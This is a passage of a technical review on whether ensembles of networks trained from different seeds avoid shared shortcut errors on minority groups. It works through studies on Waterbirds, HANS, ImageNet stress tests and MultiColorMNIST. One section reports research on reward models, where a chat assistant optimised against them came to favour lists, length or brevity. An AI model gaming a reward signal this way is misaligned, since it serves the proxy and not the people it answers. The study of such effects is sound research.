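The two accounts mostly describe different data. Allen-Zhu and Li call their features "symmetric" and say this is why the random initial weights decide which one a network learns, though their proof allows one feature to be consistently stronger than the other. In the data with a noisy linear feature, by contrast, one feature was so much simpler that the initial weights made no difference. Shah and colleagues found both patterns with the same kind of network. When all the slabs were alike, different seeds led to different features. They suggest that ensembles help in practice by combining several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, and not by learning complex ones such as shape.

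Whether Waterbirds members share their errors would then depend on how much easier the background is to learn than the bird. An experiment could measure how large the difference must be for members to share their errors by making one feature harder to learn in small steps, keeping its predictive value fixed, and training many seeds at each step. If the fraction of seeds that learn the harder feature drops abruptly from one half to zero, members should often share all their errors. If it falls gradually, they should share only some of their errors on many datasets. Scimeca and colleagues provide one point on this curve. Colour needed about a quarter as many parameters as size, and that was enough for colour to dominate in all three architectures.

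Variety among features is not enough to help a minority group, because networks that rely on different features can fail on the same images. One seed might produce a network that relies on the colour of water and another seed a network that relies on the texture of trees, but both would misclassify a gull in front of bamboo.

Minority images also differ from the incomplete images in the multi-view account in a way that makes averaging less effective. Suppose a car photo shows only the headlights, and half of the networks have learned to detect headlights while the other half have learned to detect wheels. In round numbers, a headlight network gives "car" a score of 1. A wheel network gives it 0, and other classes get at most about 0.1 from chance resemblances. The average score for "car" is 0.5, well above that of any other class. The wheel networks score every class near 0, so they don't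 change which class wins.

Networks that rely on the background give the gull in front of bamboo a high score for the wrong class, "landbird". If that score is 1, and the networks that rely on the bird give "waterbird" a score of 1, the average is correct only when the bird networks are in the majority. A modest share of networks that use the right feature is enough on an ordinary incomplete image, but a minority image may require more than half. The gains that Allen-Zhu and Li measured on CIFAR therefore do not carry over directly to the worst group, even if different seeds lead to different features there.

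### Separate pretraining

The networks discussed so far started from independent random weights, whereas the members of a Waterbirds ensemble usually share pretrained ones. This could matter because starting weights can affect which features a network uses. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues took networks that already relied on 7-slabs and continued training them on data that also contained a linear feature. The networks started to use the linear feature but kept some of their reliance on the slabs. When the researchers first mixed the starting weights half and half with random ones, the networks ended up using only the linear feature. Good starting weights can thus reduce reliance on a shortcut, but members that share starting weights also share any bias in them.

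Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared the effects of varying the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one on human preferences five times, also with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The pretraining seed determined both a model's initial weights and the sample of text it saw, so changing it varied more than changing the seed in a plain ensemble does.

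The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation data, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 points. They disagreed much more about answers that a language model had produced to get a high score from one of them. Models that shared their pretraining with that scoring model also tended to overrate these answers, while models with separate pretraining rated them lower.

Eisenstein and colleagues then formed ensembles of five. In one test, a language model wrote several summaries of a Reddit post, and the reward models picked the one with the highest mean score. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary was better than one from the original language model. For the largest models in the ensembles, the win rates were:

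| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining more than doubled the gain from averaging. The judge had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it might have shared their errors. But ensembles also beat single models when Eisenstein and colleagues used an unrelated language model as the judge.

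Some errors survived even separate pretraining. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant to maximise the reward, the share of its answers that contained lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. This happened with the full ensemble and with three of its members used individually. On a second task, summaries doubled in length. On a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, and the kind of ensemble made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the models for this third task had learned the same simple strategy of rewarding short answers. This fits the pattern in the artificial data, since length and formatting are very easy features to learn. It is also a harsh test, because training against a reward model pushes the assistant towards answers that the model wrongly scores highly, whereas test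 photos of gulls are not chosen to fool a classifier.

Newer work on language models has similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares two judge models fine-tuned from the same base model with the same procedure but different seeds. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second model raised the ensemble's effective size, the equivalent number of judges with independent errors, by only 0.11. These numbers are rough because they come from a single pair of models.

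Changing the seed, in contrast, matters a great deal for average loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that ensembles of small language models pretrained from scratch got most of their benefit from changing either the initial weights or the order of the data, with data order helping slightly more. This result doesn't contradict the others, because a lower loss need not mean fewer wrong answers.

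### Errors shared between different models

If changing the seed does too little, one could combine models with different architectures and training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such models make the same errors, using the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random, and 60% of the time on the second, compared with 33% at random.

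Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but the differences were only about 7 percentage points each on the larger leaderboard. Pairs of accurate models agreed more than pairs of weak ones, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. Part of this agreement may have nothing to do with shortcuts, because when the answer key is wrong, good models that give the correct answer are all marked wrong. This measure of agreement is no use for Waterbirds, which has only two classes, so two networks that misclassify the same bird always give the same wrong answer. The relevant measure there is how often they are wrong on the same images.

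Correlations between numerical errors translate more easily into a limit on averaging. If M estimates have errors of equal size and every pair has correlation r, their average is as precise as the average of

M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical guesses. Single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 of them were worth about 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.591, or about 1.7. Repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which gives a limit of about 1.1. Using different models therefore helped, but not by much, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

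Vision-language models show a similar pattern. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) found that 17 of them, from eight families, were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, errors shared within families made the majority wrong even though the best single model was right. These models differ far more than the members of a seed ensemble do, so much of the overlap in their errors presumably comes from similar training data and from questions that are hard for any model.

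Combining models can still help. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports that pairs of language models, combined by plain averaging and other rules, outperformed the better model in the pair on most tasks. The exception was MMLU, the same family of multiple-choice questions that Kim and colleagues studied. The paper suggests that combining models helps little when one model already succeeds or both fail.

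In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, compared with 15.7% for the vote, so at least one model had the right answer in about nine out of ten of the vote's errors.

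## Seeds that differ on stress tests, and what averaging does to them

Networks that differ only in their seed can score very differently on stress tests, even when their test accuracy is practically equal. This is the best evidence that the seed can affect which shortcut a network learns or how much it relies on it, and therefore how it fails on minority images.

### Equal accuracy, unequal behaviour

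D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a much larger network, from one set of pretrained weights. They tested both sets of networks on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial damage such as pixelation or blur to ordinary test images, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across networks.

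| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNets' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

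Even equally good networks would differ somewhat in accuracy by chance. D'Amour and colleagues estimated that chance alone would produce a spread as large as the ResNets' on ObjectNet about 0.2% of the time, and one as large as their spread on ordinary ImageNet 20% of the time. Some networks therefore really were better on ObjectNet, while the differences in ordinary accuracy may have been noise.

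Their text experiment measures a shortcut more directly. They pretrained five copies of BERT with different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 networks performed about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and human ratings. The stress test pairs "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". A network that doesn't use gender should rate both pairs the same. D'Amour and colleagues calculated the difference between the two ratings for many professions and correlated it with the share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks and was only weakly related to their performance on the main task.

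In a third experiment, ten networks fine-tuned from different seeds to classify skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. But chance could easily explain the variation for three of the four skin types tested. For the fourth, with 798 images, the p-value was 0.03, and with four tests, at least one p-value this low would occur by chance about 11% of the time. This is weak evidence that the seed matters for particular groups of patients.

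Newer work has found far larger differences between seeds on other properties. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that small changes to an input will not change a network's prediction. This rate had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points across ten seeds.

### Failures that no new seed will fix

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these seed-dependent failures from structural ones, in which a network cannot get the best ordinary test accuracy without the shortcut. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The surgeons may have known things that the photo does not show, so the ink adds real information. Any network that predicts as well as possible on such photos must use it, whatever its seed.

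If the image contains enough information to get the label right without the shortcut, the failure is avoidable and the seed can matter.

A minority group can contain both kinds of failure. Waterbirds has 3,554 training images with a land background, and only 56 of them show waterbirds, so the odds are about 62 to 1 in favour of a landbird. To maximise accuracy on images like these, a network should answer "waterbird" only if the bird's appearance is more than 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. A clearly visible gull might meet this threshold, but a small, blurred one might not. The best possible network for the training distribution would then misclassify the blurred gull, and most seeds probably would too. The same network would classify the clear gull correctly, so an error on that image is avoidable even with this training data.

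The seed should matter more when the training set has no minority images at all, because the background then predicts the labels as well as the bird does. Liu and colleagues' results fit this. The margin they report around worst-group accuracy is 1.5 points on ordinary Waterbirds and 6.9 points when bird and background are perfectly correlated.

An error that every seed makes may still be avoidable with the same data. Simplicity bias alone can produce such an error, as it did in Shah and colleagues' data with the noisy linear feature.

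### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a much wider spread on text. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples.

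On new MNLI pairs, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 models were right on 6,526 and wrong on 526. A typical model made about 1,570 errors, so every other model shared about a third of them. McCoy and colleagues suspect that some of the pairs every model got wrong are mislabeled.

They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose three shortcuts:

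- Lexical overlap: answer "implies" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise.
- Subsequence: answer "implies" whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise.
- Constituent: answer "implies" whenever the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

Each shortcut is right on half of its categories and wrong on the other half. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although the words overlap. HANS counts the other two MNLI answers as "does not imply", so guessing would score 50%.

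Every model scored at least 93% where the shortcuts gave the right answer, but accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across models where lexical overlap gave the wrong answer. The range was even wider for some types of sentence.

| Why the hypothesis does not follow | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Premise contains a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
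| Premise contains a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Premise joins two nouns with "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Premise is passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Accuracy varied greatly with the seed on sentences with swapped subjects and objects but hardly at all on passives, which nearly every model got wrong every time. Almost all models also failed when the subsequence shortcut was wrong, with an average accuracy of 5% and a maximum of 14%. The sceptic is therefore right about only some of the sentences where a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

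HANS may exaggerate how much seeds differ in general. *ConjNLI* (2020) describes earlier work that attributed unstable results on such tests largely to the similarity of their examples. HANS builds its sentences from a few templates, so a model that gets one swapped sentence right tends to get the others right. ConjNLI's test, which has more varied sentences, gave a standard deviation of only 0.59 points across ten seeds, though it used a different model, RoBERTa. Photos of waterbirds on land are also varied, which may be one reason worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds varies by a few points between seeds rather than by 50.

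Separate pretraining makes the models differ more. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT agreed on 88% of the HANS examples where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, while models with different pretraining seeds agreed on 82%. A majority vote can raise accuracy by at most the rate at which its members disagree, which is 12 points with shared pretraining and 18 with separate pretraining.

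### Different cues, or the same cue to different degrees

The effect of averaging two networks that behave differently depends on whether they rely on different cues or on the same cue to different degrees.

Suppose three members all use the background, but to different degrees. In the simplest case, every image that one member gets right is also classified correctly by any member that uses the background less. If their accuracies on a minority group are 50%, 60% and 70%, a majority vote scores 60%, the same as the middle member. Now suppose the three members use different cues, and each fails on a different third of the group. Each scores 67%, but the vote is right on every image because only one member is wrong on each. This is the best case, since different cues can also mislead on the same images.

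The test sentences in the sentence similarity experiment vary the gender of one person. The networks mostly use this same cue, but differ in how strongly it affects their ratings.

The HANS accuracies alone don't show which kind of variation is present. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, investigated this with the models that McCoy and colleagues had trained. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs at points along a straight line between the weights of two models. The loss stayed low between some models and peaked in the middle between others, which sorted the models into two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words, while those in the larger cluster took account of grammar but tended to follow the constituent shortcut.

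So the models did rely on different cues, and the ones that did well on lexical overlap were not better at everything. The models also differed in how strongly they relied on those cues, since those near the border between the clusters behaved a little like models in the other cluster. Juneja and colleagues note that similar studies of image classifiers have nearly always found a single cluster, at least among networks that start from the same pretrained weights. Members of Waterbirds ensembles usually do start from the same weights, so they may differ more in how strongly they rely on a cue than in which cues they use.

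Ensemble members that rely on the same cue can still make different errors. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks to predict kidney injury from hospital records, then changed the recorded time of day in the test data and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant. The changes affected two networks that differed only in their seed, one much more than the other. But most of the flipped decisions were for different patients or times in the two networks, so the more sensitive network didn't just make the other's errors plus some extra ones.

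Networks that did well on one kind of damage did not reliably do well on others, which suggests that they differed in more than how much they relied on a single cue. The pixelation results don't show which cues the ResNets used.

### What averaging does with good and bad seeds

Suppose an ensemble has ten members. On a gull in front of bamboo, two members ignore the background and give "waterbird" a probability of 0.9. The other eight follow the background and give it 0.1. The mean is

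(2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.26

so the ensemble answers "landbird". A network picked at random from the ten would have been right a fifth of the time, but the ensemble is always wrong. With these probabilities, at least six of the ten members would have to ignore the background for the average to be right. Two would be enough only if the other eight were much less sure and gave "waterbird" more than 0.4.

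Averaging removes the risk of choosing a single bad seed, but it does not select the good ones. As with voting, it tends to help when most seeds are good and to hurt when most are bad.

Ensembles give more consistent results than single networks. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected standard deviations across seeds from earlier studies of medical images. For one task on lymph node metastases, the standard deviation was 2.4 points for single models and 0.5 for ensembles, and for pancreatic cancer it was 2.2 and 1.2. A low standard deviation doesn't rule out poor accuracy for some patients, because an ensemble can fail on the same patients whichever seeds are used.

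McCoy and colleagues did not build an ensemble, but their mean accuracies put an upper limit on the accuracy of a majority vote. A vote is right on an example only if more than half of the members are, so its accuracy can be at most twice the members' mean. For swapped subjects and objects, this maximum is about 38%, while the best single model scored 66%. For passives, it is about 2%. A vote could do much worse than these limits. If the examples within each type are nearly interchangeable, a random seed is more likely to be wrong than right on almost every example, so a large vote would get almost all of them wrong.

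D'Amour and colleagues averaged their 50 ResNets. As they added networks to the ensemble, accuracy rose on both ordinary images and the stress tests, so averaging beat the typical network on both. The ensemble needed more members to beat the best single network on the stress tests than on ordinary images, and on pixelated images even all 50 were not enough. If the networks' accuracies on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 should score about 25%, compared with the mean of 19.7%. Averaging probably also helps more on ImageNet than it would on Waterbirds, because with 1,000 classes the members' wrong predictions can be spread across many different answers.

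In *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), D'Amour compares averaging to a problem in causal inference. If several contradictory causal models fit the data equally well, their average is rarely the correct model. The comparison is a little too pessimistic for classifiers, which only need to rank the correct class first, but it fits the ten-member example.

### Choosing a member instead

The alternative is to test every member on the minority group and keep the best one. In the ten-member example, this would find one of the two networks that ignore the background. D'Amour and colleagues favour such selection when seeds differ a lot, and they note that one can also discard the members that fail the test and average the rest. Averaging only the two good members gives the gull a waterbird probability of 0.9.

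Ordinary validation data are not enough to identify the seeds that do best on a stress test. In a replication of the HANS experiment with 100 models, D'Amour and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.07 between accuracy on MNLI and accuracy on HANS. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that ordinary validation may not even identify the best seeds for ordinary test data. It fine-tuned a BERT model 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, and the 15% of models with the best validation scores did only 0.09% better than average on the test set.

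Selection therefore needs validation images with known labels and backgrounds, so someone must have identified the shortcut in advance. It also needs enough minority images to tell the members apart. With 100 waterbirds on land and a true accuracy of 60%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. Suppose the true accuracies of ten members have a standard deviation of 3 points. Picking the member with the highest true accuracy would gain 4.6 points over the average member. If the measurement errors are independent, picking the member with the highest measured accuracy would gain only about 2.4 points.

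Selection also works only if at least one member is good. None of the 100 BERT models got more than 4% of the passives right, so selecting the best one would help as little there as averaging.

### How many seeds a claimed gain needs

If worst-group accuracy changes from seed to seed, an ensemble can look better than a single network because the single network had an unlucky seed. Sanchez and colleagues studied this problem for claims that one medical imaging model is better than another. The usual test only considers the uncertainty from having a limited number of test images. They add the variation between seeds, which for image segmentation gives

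SE² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B²

where δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations across seeds for the two methods. More test images reduce the first term but not the other two. If both standard deviations are 1 point, a measured lead of 1 point has about a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction, even with unlimited test images. In their simulations, a lead had to exceed about 3 points to be reliable.

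Worst-group accuracy tends to vary more than this. Roder and Schweighofer's spread on Waterbirds was 3.3 points. If both methods had a standard deviation of that size, one would have to lead the other by nearly 8 points in a comparison of single runs. Sanchez and colleagues also expect the problem to be worse for subgroups than for overall accuracy, but they did not test this. Their estimates of seed variation come from small datasets.

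Averaging the results of several runs reduces the seed terms. If a method's results have standard deviation σ across seeds, then to detect a true gain Δ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 15.7 · σ² / Δ²

runs. The table applies this to three values of σ.

| True gain | σ = 1 point | σ = 3.3 points | σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 171 | 393 |
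| 2 points | 4 | 43 | 99 |
| 3 points | 2 | 19 | 44 |
| 5 points | 1 | 7 | 16 |

The smallest numbers are too optimistic because σ also has to be estimated from the same few runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs and arrived at the same figures of 16, 44 and 99 runs. Most papers on Waterbirds report three to five runs.

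Repeating an ensemble experiment 19 times with five members each would mean training 95 networks. Comparing each ensemble's accuracy with the average accuracy of its members takes less compute. A lucky set of seeds raises both accuracies, so the difference between them should vary less than either one.

Detecting a change in the share of seeds that avoid the shortcut is harder still, because each network contributes only a yes or a no. For a similar problem in reinforcement learning, *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) calculated how many seeds it would take to compare how often two architectures learn a task at all. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take 93 seeds, and a difference of 5 points would take 369. It also found that extra seeds cannot make up for a narrow set of test cases. Similarly, a result from a few dozen photos of waterbirds on land may not hold for other photos,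 however many networks one trains.

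## One shortcut or many, easy or hard to learn

Whether members make the same errors on minority images depends partly on how many shortcuts the training images contain and how hard each one is to learn. If there are many shortcuts, members may rely on different ones, and their errors may partly cancel. Every member learns a very easy shortcut and none learns a very hard one, so averaging can help most when the difficulty is in between and only some members learn the shortcut.

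### Two wrong members and a right average

An ensemble can be right when every member is wrong, but only if there are three or more classes. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the task of telling dogs, cows and camels apart. In the imaginary training images, the dogs are black and stand on a floor, the cows are dotted and stand on grass, and the camels are brown and stand on sand. The animal's shape also identifies the class. Lin and colleagues call shape an invariant feature because it still predicts the label when the background and fur no longer do.

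Suppose that one network uses shape and background, while another uses shape and fur. Both classify the training images correctly. A test image then shows a brown dog on grass, and the networks give these scores:

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average is right even though both networks are wrong, because each network gives "dog" some support for the animal's shape and gives the remaining 0.6 to a different wrong class. With only two classes, both scores of 0.6 would go to the same wrong class, and the average would be wrong too.

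Averaging also fails if the members are too confident in their wrong answers. If each network gave 0.2 to "dog" and 0.8 to the wrong class it predicts, the averages would be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the ensemble would be wrong. With K classes, the true class must have an average probability above 1/K to win, even when the rest is spread evenly over the other classes. A majority vote cannot correct an error like this, because no member votes for the true class.

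The example also shows what happens to the worst group. Suppose that the same pattern holds for every dog, so that shape always adds 0.4 to the score for "dog" and the other cue adds 0.6 to the class it points to. There are nine combinations of background and fur, and the ensemble makes these predictions:

| | Black fur | Brown fur | Dotted fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Dog (both members right) | Dog (one right) | Dog (one right) |
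| Grass | Dog (one right) | Dog (neither right) | Cow (neither right) |
| Sand | Dog (one right) | Camel (neither right) | Dog (neither right) |

Each network is right on three of the nine kinds of dog, and the ensemble is right on seven. If all nine are equally common, the ensemble raises accuracy from 33% to 78%. But worst-group accuracy is zero for each network and for the ensemble, because they all misclassify brown dogs on sand and dotted dogs on grass. In these two groups, both shortcuts point to the same wrong class.

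Lin and colleagues came up with the example to explain a result from real networks. They studied WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of two networks instead of their predictions. One network was CLIP, trained on a large collection of captioned images, and the other was a copy of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. They tested both networks and the averaged one on ImageNet and on five other image sets with classes from ImageNet, including sketches and objects in unusual poses. The averaged network correctly classified many images that both original networks had got wrong, especially in the five other sets. The reverse, an error on an image that both had got right, happened on only about 0.5% of the images in each set.

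This is weaker evidence about seed ensembles. CLIP and its fine-tuned copy learned from different data, so they probably differed more than two seeds do. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, so two networks can easily give different wrong answers. Averaging weights is also not the same as averaging predictions, although Lin and colleagues show that the two are equivalent in their theoretical model when the networks have no features in common.

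Confidence mattered in these experiments too. On ImageNet-A, a set of photos that an earlier network had misclassified, the fine-tuned network was right 37% of the time, but its average confidence was above 70%. On some test sets, among the images that exactly one of the two original networks classified correctly, the averaged network did worse than the better of the two. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned network dominating the average even when it was wrong. This should be less of a problem for seed ensembles, whose members usually have similar overall confidence.

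### A calculation with six shortcuts

Lin and colleagues extend the example to a task with three classes, four invariant features and six spurious ones. Two networks each learn two invariant features and three spurious ones, with none in common. In training, every feature points to the true class. In the test data, each spurious feature still does so with probability 1 − p and otherwise points to one of the three classes at random, so it points to each wrong class with probability p/3. A network counts how many of its features point to each class and predicts the class with the most.

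With p = 0.9, each spurious feature points to the true class with probability 0.4 and to each wrong class with probability 0.3. The two invariant features always give the true class two points, so a single network can fail in two ways:

- All three spurious features point to the same wrong class, which then wins by 3 to 2. This has probability 2 × 0.3³ = 5.4%.
- Two point to one wrong class and the third to the other, so the true class ties with a wrong class at 2 to 2. This has probability 6 × 0.3³ = 16.2%, and the network is wrong half of the time.

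The expected accuracy is

1 − 2(p/3)³ − ½ · 6(p/3)³ = 1 − 5p³/27 = 86.5%

Proposition 1 in the main text gives this accuracy as 1 − p³/9, or 91.9%, but this formula includes only the errors from ties. The proof in the appendix gives 86.5%, and Lin and colleagues got 86.6% in a simulation.

In the ensemble, the true class starts with four points, and the six spurious features decide the rest. A wrong class can win only if at least five of the six point to it, and can tie only if at least four do. Adding up these cases gives

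1 − 2p⁵/81 − 17p⁶/729 = 97.3%

so averaging cuts the error from 13.5% to 2.7%.

The two networks use different features, so their errors are independent and both are wrong on only 1.8% of the images (0.135 squared). Most of the gain of 10.8 percentage points must therefore come from images that only one network gets right. On these images the average usually predicts the true class, because the true class can lead by as many as five points in the network that is right, while the wrong class leads by at most one point in the other.

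This also works with two classes. Under the same rules, but with unreliable features pointing to either class with equal probability, a single network would be 90.9% accurate at p = 0.9 and the ensemble 96.1%. Having several shortcuts could therefore help in a two-class task such as Waterbirds, as long as the shortcuts do not all mislead at once and the networks are less confident when they are wrong.

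If all six spurious features point to the same wrong class, both networks are wrong by 3 to 2 and the ensemble is wrong by 6 to 4, so all three have 0% accuracy on such images. These images make up only 0.15% of the test data, so they barely affect average accuracy. But if we treat each combination of class and spurious features as a group, worst-group accuracy is zero with or without averaging.

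In some groups, averaging reduces accuracy. Suppose five spurious features point to one wrong class and the sixth points to the other wrong class. One network is then always wrong, and the other has a tie and is right half the time, so their average accuracy is 25%. The ensemble gives the first wrong class five points and the true class four, so it is always wrong.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble may still rely heavily on spurious features and fail in the worst case. They study average accuracy because a worst-case analysis cannot explain why averaging often works so well on new kinds of data. Their result therefore supports averaging when a user expects shortcuts to fail in many different combinations, but it does not guarantee any improvement for a group in which all the shortcuts fail together.

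Waterbirds looks more like the second situation, because replacing the background replaces all of its cues at once. The relevant count is the number of shortcuts that can fail independently.

### When members share their shortcuts

The two networks in this calculation have no spurious features in common, which is the best case for averaging. Lin and colleagues also derive a more general formula, Proposition 2, for networks that share some of them. Let each network use n_v invariant and n_s spurious features, and let ρ be the fraction of its spurious features that the other network also uses. When the numbers of features are large, the expected accuracies are approximately

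Single network: F(t), where t = (1 − p)√n_s + n_v/√n_s

Ensemble of two: F(t · √(2/(1 + ρ)))

F increases with its input and also depends on p. If the networks share no spurious features, averaging multiplies t by √2, or about 1.41. If they share half, the factor is 1.15. If they share all of them, it is 1, so the ensemble is no more accurate than one network. Sharing invariant features makes no difference.

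The quantity 2/(1 + ρ) equals the effective number of independent estimates, M/(1 + (M − 1)r), when M = 2 and r = ρ. For M networks, where each pair shares a fraction ρ of their shortcuts, the same argument gives a factor of √(M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ)). With ρ = 0.5, this factor cannot exceed √2 (about 1.41), the value for two networks that share no shortcuts, however large the ensemble.

Counting the cases for the smaller example, again at p = 0.9, shows the same decline:

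| Spurious features shared, out of three | Accuracy of the ensemble |
|---|---|
| None | 97.3% |
| One | 94.6% |
| Two | 90.6% |
| All three (same as a single network) | 86.5% |

Allen-Zhu and Li's networks learned different features because the data contained several that were about equally easy to learn. Lin and colleagues cite this work as evidence that different seeds can lead to different features, but in their own theory they assume which features each network has learned. The theory therefore describes what follows if networks trained from different seeds learn different features, but it can't be used to predict whether they will.

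### Thirty-two shortcuts or one

To test the theory, Lin and colleagues built a dataset called MultiColorMNIST from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image has a digit and 32 patches, each in one of ten colours. In the training images, the digit determines the colour of every patch. For example, when the digit is 5, the first patch might always be white and the second always yellow. In the test images, each patch keeps its usual colour with probability 1 − p and otherwise gets a random one. A second dataset, SingleColorMNIST, is the same except that all 32 patches carry the same signal, so there is only one shortcut.

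Lin and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer of 64 units from different random initial weights. On MultiColorMNIST, averaging two networks raised accuracy from about 71% to 79% at p = 0.7 and from about 26% to 29% at p = 0.9. On SingleColorMNIST, it made no difference. A further experiment used larger ensembles:

| Dataset | p | 1 network | 4 networks | 16 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
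| MultiColorMNIST | 0.7 | 71.7% | 84.4% | 86.8% |
| MultiColorMNIST | 0.8 | 49.3% | 62.0% | 64.9% |
| MultiColorMNIST | 0.9 | 26.7% | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| SingleColorMNIST | 0.7 | 37.4% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| SingleColorMNIST | 0.8 | 27.9% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| SingleColorMNIST | 0.9 | 19.3% | 19.2% | 19.2% |

To see which patches a network used, Lin and colleagues turned them black one at a time and measured how much its predictions changed. Different networks relied on different patches, and the ensemble relied on more of them than either network did.

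On SingleColorMNIST, the networks score almost exactly what they would if they ignored the digit completely. The colour indicates the correct digit with probability 1 − p + p/10, which is 37% at p = 0.7, 28% at p = 0.8 and 19% at p = 0.9. The networks never score more than half a percentage point above this, so they must misclassify almost every image with a misleading colour, whatever the seed. Averaging sixteen of them is therefore no more accurate than using one. This is the sceptic's case again, as in Shah and colleagues' data with a noisy linear feature.

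The ensemble improves on MultiColorMNIST by combining shortcuts that often still work, so this gain does not require the networks to rely more on the digit itself either. At p = 0.7, about 12 of the 32 patches in a typical test image still point to the correct digit. The other 20 are spread over nine wrong digits, or about two each. The few patches that a single network relies on can easily favor a wrong digit, but an ensemble that covers more patches will usually give the correct digit the most support. If all 32 patches pointed to the same wrong digit, as the background cues do for a waterbird on land, combining more of them would not help.

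Networks trained on real photographs may differ little from one another even when the photographs contain several shortcuts. *MiMu* (2025) trained networks on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine classes, with different shortcuts in the training images. The networks relied strongly on backgrounds but only weakly on watermarks. With both shortcuts present, their accuracy on new kinds of images was usually between the results for each shortcut alone. If one shortcut dominates this much, networks trained from most seeds probably rely on it, but this is only a guess because the paper did not compare seeds.

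### Making the background harder to learn

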